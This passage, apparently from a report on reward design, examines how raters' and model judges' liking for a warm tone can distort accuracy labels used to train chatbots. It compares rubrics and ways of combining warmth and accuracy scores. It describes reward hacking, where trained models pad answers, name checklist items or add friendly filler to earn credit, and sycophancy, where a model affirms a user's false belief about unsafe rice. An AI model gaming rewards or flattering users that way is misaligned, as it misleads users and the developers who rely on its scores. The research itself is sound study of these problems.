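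Short instructions can work, but it is hard to predict which ones will. Roy and colleagues invited researchers to submit methods for reducing bias towards attractive people, and tested 30 of these methods on more than 20,000 participants. Each method had to take less than seven minutes and could not mention attractiveness. Participants accepted or rejected applicants to an invented honour society based on grades, an interview score and a recommendation. Each application also included a photograph.

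Only four of the 30 methods worked. Two made people better at recognising qualified applicants and less lenient towards attractive ones, while the other two each did one of these. The most effective methods mostly gave people a concrete strategy for focusing on the relevant information, but some very similar methods had different effects. The four also worked when the irrelevant information was an applicant's political affiliation. Given these results, "mark each claim against the source" seems more likely to help with tone than "don't be swayed by tone". However, the contest tested neither instruction, and findings about attractiveness may not apply to warmth.

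### Screening out inconsistent raters

Developers can also drop unreliable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much this changes labels in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For each person, they divided the variation in ratings among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, by the variation among random sets of prompts that person had rated. A low ratio counted as consistent. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. They report that in simulated panels of five raters, removing inconsistent raters changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

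That percentage may overstate the effect. According to the paper's appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%) changed label when only the more consistent half of the raters rated them, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may include changes that came from removing the consistent raters.

It is also unclear whether the new labels are better. Two prompts on the same theme can differ considerably in how harmful they are, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between them may look inconsistent on this measure. Harm ratings can't be checked against facts, and the screening removes half the raters, who are more permissive than those it keeps. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Accuracy labels avoid part of this difficulty, because a developer can screen raters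 on claims already known to be true or false.

Asking people to rate the same item more than once measures their consistency more directly. In PRISM, one person scored the same exchange of hellos between a user and a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the difference between consistent and inconsistent raters, so developers can't pick consistent raters in advance and have to measure consistency as the raters work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-item task would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

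Showing a rater the same answer twice can't reveal a consistent halo effect, because a rater who trusts friendly answers will call the warm rice answer accurate both times and pass the test. It would be more revealing to show her the warm version first and a neutral version with the same claims later. If tone changed her verdict on one claim in ten, she would contradict herself about twice in 20 such pairs, which is too few to distinguish from carelessness. The developer would have to pool results from many raters and check whether the contradictions favour the warm version. This would measure the bias across the workforce but wouldn't show which raters have it.

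Agreement between raters doesn't rule out bias either, because a bias that all raters share increases agreement. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer different answers, perhaps ones that offer immediate emotional validation. They argue that checks based on agreement would not remove this change if colleagues under the same strain shared it. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data yet. If they are right, some of the preference for warmth in labels could come from working conditions, and better hours might reduce it more than a better rubric would.

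### Separate labels in practice

Developers began splitting up their labels several years ago, mostly for safety. In 2022 DeepMind trained a research chatbot called Sparrow using 23 rules. A rater was given one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then recorded whether it did. Raters also chose between replies, and for factual questions they judged whether a reply was plausible and whether the evidence shown with it supported it. Asking about one rule is much narrower than asking "Which reply is better?", and showing the evidence was an early example of giving raters sources. But none of these judgements separated a friendly tone from a correct claim.

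Safe RLHF, a 2023 method from Peking University, asked raters to compare each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers reported more agreement among raters on these two questions than on a single overall preference. This is encouraging for separate questions in general, but helpfulness and harmlessness conflict openly when someone asks how to pick a lock, so raters can easily tell them apart. Warmth and accuracy seldom conflict so visibly, and raters who confuse them may agree with one another just as often.

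More recent schemes, including HealthBench, HUMAINE and the harm definitions from 2026, require more judgements. The raters who chose only one category of harm show that providing a separate box for each judgement doesn't guarantee that raters make each one separately. None of these schemes hides the tone from the people or models that judge accuracy.

### A rubric for the rice answers

The rubric in the table is an invented example that uses some of these ideas. Calibration means expressing doubt about doubtful claims. Higher scores are better for accuracy and calibration, and worse for unwarranted agreement. A higher warmth score is neither good nor bad in itself.

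| Quality | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The main claim is false | The main claim is true, but another claim is false | Every claim is true |
| Calibration | States a false or doubtful main claim without caution, or hedges a well-established one | Does this only with a minor claim | Expresses doubt about every false or doubtful claim and about no well-established one |
| Warmth | No thanks, sympathy, encouragement or good wishes | One such expression | Two or more |
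| Unwarranted agreement | No undeserved praise, and no support for a false belief or hope | Undeserved praise only | Supports something false that the user believes or hopes |

Different raters would score each quality, using different material. Accuracy raters would get a neutrally worded version of the answer and the food-safety guidance. Calibration raters would get the original wording and the fact-check results, since they need to know which claims are doubtful. Warmth raters would see the original without the fact-check, so that learning of an error doesn't make the answer seem less friendly. Raters of unwarranted agreement would need the user's question, the original answer and the fact-check.

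The next table shows scores for the two rice answers and for the curt "yes" and sympathetic "no" that illustrated the difference between warmth and sycophancy.

| Answer | Accuracy | Calibration | Warmth | Unwarranted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm "yes" ("Great question, and well done…") | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Plain "no" ("No. Throw it away…") | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes, if reheated" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
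| "I'm sorry, I know it's a waste, but please throw it out" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The warm "yes" scores 0 for accuracy because its main claim, that the user will be fine, is false. Its advice to reheat the rice thoroughly would be sensible for rice that had been in the fridge, but the main claim is still false. It scores 0 for calibration because it expresses no doubt. The plain "no" is suitably cautious in saying that bacteria "can" make a toxin. It states without hedging that reheating does not destroy the toxin, which is well established.

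Accuracy and calibration have the same scores in all four rows, but they can differ. "I think reheating makes it safe, but I'm not certain" would score 0 for accuracy and 2 for calibration, because the stated doubt would give a user a reason to check. Assertive wording can hide errors, so confidence needs its own score and should not raise the accuracy score.

A developer would have to fix some weaknesses in the rubric. An answer that says only "Rice is a popular food" would get full marks for accuracy, so the form also needs a question about whether the answer addresses the user's question. The warmth score counts friendly expressions, which is easy to do reliably, but a reader may find two kind and six tiresome. Undeserved praise counts towards both warmth and unwarranted agreement. The developer should check the anchors with Smith and Kendall's sorting step, then test them on warm and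 neutral versions of the same claims. The developer must decide separately how to combine the scores for training.

Warmth and unwarranted agreement need separate lines even though their scores are identical for the first two answers. If the developer added them into one score for how pleasing an answer is, the curt "yes" and the sympathetic "no" would both score 2. A penalty on that score, meant to reduce sycophancy, would then penalize the "yes", which could make the user ill, as much as the "no", which is true.

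## Training on separate warmth and accuracy scores

A developer who has separate scores for warmth and accuracy still has to combine them, because training optimizes for a single reward. If the developer adds them up, a friendly tone can again offset a mistake, which is the problem separate scores were meant to solve.

### A weighted sum

The simplest rule gives warmth a weight w between 0 and 1 and gives accuracy the rest:

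reward = (1 − w) × accuracy + w × warmth

Suppose raters score two answers from 0 to 4. A warm but wrong answer gets 1 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, while a plain but correct answer gets 4 for accuracy and 1 for warmth. With a weight of w on warmth and 1 − w on accuracy, their rewards are 1 + 3w and 4 − 3w. The rewards are equal when w is 0.50, and the correct answer earns more at any lower w.

This assumes that tone has no effect on the accuracy score. If the wrong answer's accuracy score instead rises by 14% of the warmth difference, in line with the cross-effect on perceived competence that Kadambi and colleagues found, it gains 0.14 × 3, or 0.42, and reaches 1.42. The two answers then tie at a weight of about 0.46.

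The leak makes little difference in this case because the error is so serious. Suppose the warm answer contains only a minor error and deserves 3 for accuracy. The two answers then tie at a warmth weight of 0.25 without the leak and about 0.16 with it. A developer who chose a weight of 0.20 to favour the fully correct answer would end up rewarding the flawed one.

A score can also affect the ranking more than its weight suggests if it varies more than the other score. Suppose warmth has a weight of 0.2 and accuracy 0.8, and a chatbot's answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1.2 for warmth and 0.3 for accuracy. Multiplying each standard deviation by its weight gives 0.24 for both, so warmth affects the ranking as much as accuracy does, despite having a quarter of the weight. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, describes this problem in a common training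 method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

*GDPO* (2026) proposes putting each reward on a common scale within the group of answers before adding them. In its tests on the use of software tools, the correctness reward kept improving throughout training. But if all the answers are about equally accurate, rescaling magnifies small differences in their accuracy scores, which may be rating errors.

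### An accuracy threshold

Another option is a threshold rule, which always counts accuracy but counts warmth only when the accuracy score reaches a minimum. The table continues the illustration with a minimum of 3 and a weight of 0.6 on warmth, which is high enough to give the wrong answer the higher weighted sum.

| Answer | Accuracy score | Warmth score | Weighted sum | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
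| Warm but wrong | 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Plain but right | 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Warm and right | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Warm but wrong, error missed | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The threshold ranks the plain, correct answer above the warm, wrong one, and still rewards a correct answer for being warm. It does not protect against an error the rater missed, as the last row shows. Raters may often miss errors, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most of them.

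A threshold can also magnify a small halo effect. Suppose raters' accuracy scores for a plain answer average 2.8, just below the minimum, so its reward is 0.4 × 2.8, or 1.12. A warm version with the same claims gains 0.42 in accuracy from the leak and passes with 3.22. The leak raises its reward from 1.12 to 3.69. Under the weighted sum, the same leak would have added only 0.17. Phasing warmth into the reward as accuracy rises would make the jump smaller.

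*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule that treats some criteria as essential. An answer gets zero reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. This prevents a chatbot from offsetting a serious failure by doing well on other criteria, but it also gives a nearly correct answer the same reward as a hopeless one, so the chatbot has less to learn from.

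A chatbot might also learn to score well on accuracy without being useful. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward based on how many of an answer's claims have support. An irrelevant true claim counted as much as a relevant one, so a chatbot could raise its score by adding filler.

### Sums and groups in medical training

The best evidence on combining scores comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions. Another model checked its answers against a list of criteria, and they varied how they turned the results into a reward. They measured coverage, which is how much of a detailed checklist an answer satisfies, and appropriateness, which is how well it meets doctor-written criteria not used in training.

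| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

With a weighted sum, the model covered more of the checklist but was much less likely to give the user the right advice clearly. The researchers attribute this to how much effort each criterion takes. Just naming a checklist item raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the answer's most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Warmth also takes little effort. Any chatbot can add "Happy to help!", but saying whether reheating makes rice safe requires some knowledge of microbiology.

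Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The researchers still added the groups' scores together, so the model kept earning more reward by adding material, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. One overall score worked as well as the rewritten groups. The results therefore weigh against rewarding each criterion separately, but they don't show that a strict threshold is necessary. An overall score has a particular disadvantage for warmth and accuracy because it encourages the judge to rely on a general impression.

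A weighted sum reduced appropriateness less in science and general dialogue than in medicine, and increased it in writing. None of the experiments tested warmth, and a language model judged all the answers.

Warmth and accuracy shouldn't be in the same all-or-nothing group, because a plain, correct answer would earn nothing. Grouping them would also push training towards warmth rather than accuracy, because the benefit of meeting one criterion more often is proportional to the chance of meeting the others. If a chatbot is accurate 90% of the time and warm 20% of the time, and the two are independent, a small increase in how often it is warm earns 4.5 times as much as an equal increase in how often it is accurate. Training should reward accuracy whether or not the answer is warm, and reward warmth only when the answer is accurate.

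### Separate reward models

A developer can train one reward model on accuracy labels and another on warmth labels, then combine their scores while training the chatbot. The accuracy and warmth labels can each come from the raters best able to judge that quality, and the developer can change how much each score counts without collecting new labels. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a similar division for AI search, in which factual grounding is a firm requirement and users' preferences are a separate goal.

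Separate warmth and accuracy models still need a rule for combining their scores. In Meta's experiment with heart emojis, the helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose. If tone has influenced the accuracy labels, a model trained on them will also learn that influence.

One reward model can instead predict several scores. Wang and colleagues trained a model on all five HelpSteer2 scales. It scored lower overall than the helpfulness-only model but slightly higher on the most difficult chat comparisons (85.5 against 84.2). They note that using helpfulness alone avoids conflicts between scales and the need to choose weights. However, raters then make the trade-off themselves when they decide how helpful an answer is.

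Developers can also estimate the weights from data. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 language models compare pairs of answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and correctness. They calculated which weights on those qualities best predicted a set of reference choices. Applying these weights raised the models' average agreement with the reference choices from 66.5% to 72.0% on new pairs. Many of those choices were human or AI preferences, though, so better agreement doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. If people chose warm answers because they mistook them for accurate ones, the fitted weights would reproduce the mistake.

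### Removing tone from a reward

Developers can also limit the influence of tone statistically, by estimating how much the reward rises with warmth and subtracting that amount from each answer's reward. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews related methods, including adjustments for length and reward models that separate length from quality.

The main objection to subtracting warmth's estimated effect from the reward is that it also penalizes warmth that belongs to a good answer. Someone who has just received a frightening diagnosis may need sympathy as well as facts, and a chatbot may sound warmer because it understands the problem. Suppose a reward depends only on quality, but quality and warmth correlate at 0.3. With everything measured in standard deviations, a regression of reward on warmth has a slope of 0.3. Subtracting the estimated effect would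 lower the reward for an answer two standard deviations warmer than average by 0.6, even though its tone had not affected the original reward.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by using warm and plain versions of the same claims to estimate how much warmth raises accuracy scores, then correcting only those scores. Tone should not affect accuracy scores, and warmth keeps its own score and weight. In the illustration, subtracting 0.14 for each extra point of warmth returns the wrong answer's accuracy from 1.42 to 1, and the tie to 0.50. But the correction is an average, so if tone sways raters only on unfamiliar subjects, it will unfairly penalise warm answers on subjects they know well.

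Zhou and colleagues instead retrain the judges, using examples in which the worse answer has a distracting feature such as cheerfulness. They report that this reduced the judges' biases while largely preserving their general ability. Like human raters who practise only on warm answers that are wrong, the judges might learn to penalise cheerfulness. The test would not reveal this, because the cheerful answer is always the worse one in the test as well.

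### Model judges in place of human raters

Language models can score far more answers than people can, but they may also let their judgment of one quality influence their score for another. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 models that graded students' essays. The scores for different qualities still had an average correlation of 0.26 after adjustment for how good the essays were and how strict each model was.

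The models at first seemed to show more halo than trained human raters, but the people and models had graded different essays on different scales. Sunkavalli then had models grade two sets of essays on the scales the human raters had used. No model showed more halo on either set than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the results changed so much with the method of calculation.

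Asking for each score in a separate request reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 in a test of six models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its judges assess one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects. But each request still includes the friendly wording, just as separate human raters still see it.

To test the effect of tone, Zhou and colleagues took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. They had a language model rewrite the rejected answer in a more emotional tone and the preferred one in a flatter tone, then counted how many of a judge's correct choices became wrong. They did the same for sycophancy. The table shows the range of results for four of the strongest general-purpose models they tested, which date from 2025, and for seven reward models.

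| Judges | Correct choices lost to emotional tone | Correct choices lost to sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2 | 3.0–8.3% | 8.1–14.8% |
| Seven reward models | 4.7–14.9% | 10.5–20.5% |

Sycophancy did more damage than tone to the choices of 16 of the 18 judges in the study, which fits the audits of human preference labels. Some of the changes in judges' choices are probably noise, since across all 12 biases tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct choices to wrong ones but also 291 wrong choices to correct ones.

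*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found less cause for concern. Its six LLM judges scored one answer at a time and generally gave lower marks to answers with an added bias, such as an emotional tone or needless length. Adding a factual error lowered the average score GPT-4o gave from 9.12 to 4.00 out of 10. However, the researchers had selected original answers that GPT-4o already scored near the maximum, so a friendlier tone had little room to raise the score.

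Information about who is behind a text can also sway a model. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked a model which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. They named Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person as the backer of one plan. Naming Thiel or Musk instead of the unknown person moved the model's annotations by 12–13 percentage points.

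Camuffo and colleagues call this a halo effect, but a rich, well-connected backer might really improve a company's chances. The test also used only one pair of plans, and fame is closer to competence than to warmth. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), model judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's. A developer can avoid both problems by hiding names from the judge, which is much easier than hiding tone.

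Model judges may be least reliable on factual accuracy, the quality that matters most here. When two judges in the study by Cao and colleagues preferred different answers, they still agreed on 85.9% of comparisons of individual qualities, but on only 64.2% of those for factual accuracy. The judges also weighted the qualities differently, and one, Gemma-3-27B, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

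### How training exploits a rubric

A judge that is accurate enough for occasional grading may not be accurate enough for training, because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models check the credit that a training judge gave. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to medical questions, the share of newly earned credit that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

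The training judges often gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion or just mentioned its topic. In the rice example, such a judge might accept "Be careful about toxins when reheating rice" as stating that reheating does not destroy the toxin. Narrow criteria therefore help only if the judge requires answers to meet them in full.

A stronger judge did not fully solve the problem. The three checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the medical rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

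Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this because they covered what to include much more than what to avoid. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the damage to the weighted sum, since changing only how the criteria were combined reduced it. Both explanations can be right, because a sum does the most harm when a rubric lists many things that are easy to add.

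A warmth score that counts friendly expressions has the same weakness. A chatbot could get full marks by opening every answer with thanks and closing it with good wishes, even when the user wants one number. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria during training, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list. But with only two scores, any step that left out accuracy would reward warmth alone, so a developer would need to include accuracy in every step.

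### Letting users choose the tone

Many people value warmth in chatbots, so these risks are not a reason to remove it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's list of models. Many users complained that the new model felt colder, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It then made GPT-5 friendlier and said its internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy.

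The complaints show that some users cared a great deal about how the chatbot talked to them, but not how many. People who are content rarely post about it. Some of those who complained may have missed GPT-4o's readiness to agree with them, or other habits of a model they knew well, rather than its warmth.

In November 2025 OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's choice of personalities, which included friendly, professional and efficient, and in December it added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis. Such settings let people choose a tone directly, so a company doesn't have to find one level of warmth for everyone or infer what tone people want from votes that mix tone with accuracy.

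Users of the product can therefore ask for a warmer tone without asking for different facts. But Shi and colleagues found that instructing a model to be warm can make it less accurate, so the facts may still change. A company could check for this by asking the model the same factual questions under every tone setting.

Tone settings also do not separate tone from accuracy in training. If raters compare a warm answer with a plain one, a halo effect can still influence their labels, whatever tone the user later selects. Comparing two answers written for the same tone setting would help, because they would differ less in tone, but it would not help raters notice an error that appears in both.

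Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*. They first had GPT-4o infer which features, including tone, had led people to prefer one answer over another. They then chose a set of features for each new prompt, keeping the overall mix the same as in the original data. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, following differently worded instructions for the same features, and learned from a comparison between them.

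This largely prevented the model from drifting towards a few popular features over repeated rounds of training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, its win rate rose by 7.66 percentage points, about two points more than with a standard method. But the method also preserves any bias in the original mix. If people had chosen some warm answers because those answers seemed more accurate, the method would count those choices as a preference for warmth. Kim and colleagues did not report whether the model was equally accurate in every tone.
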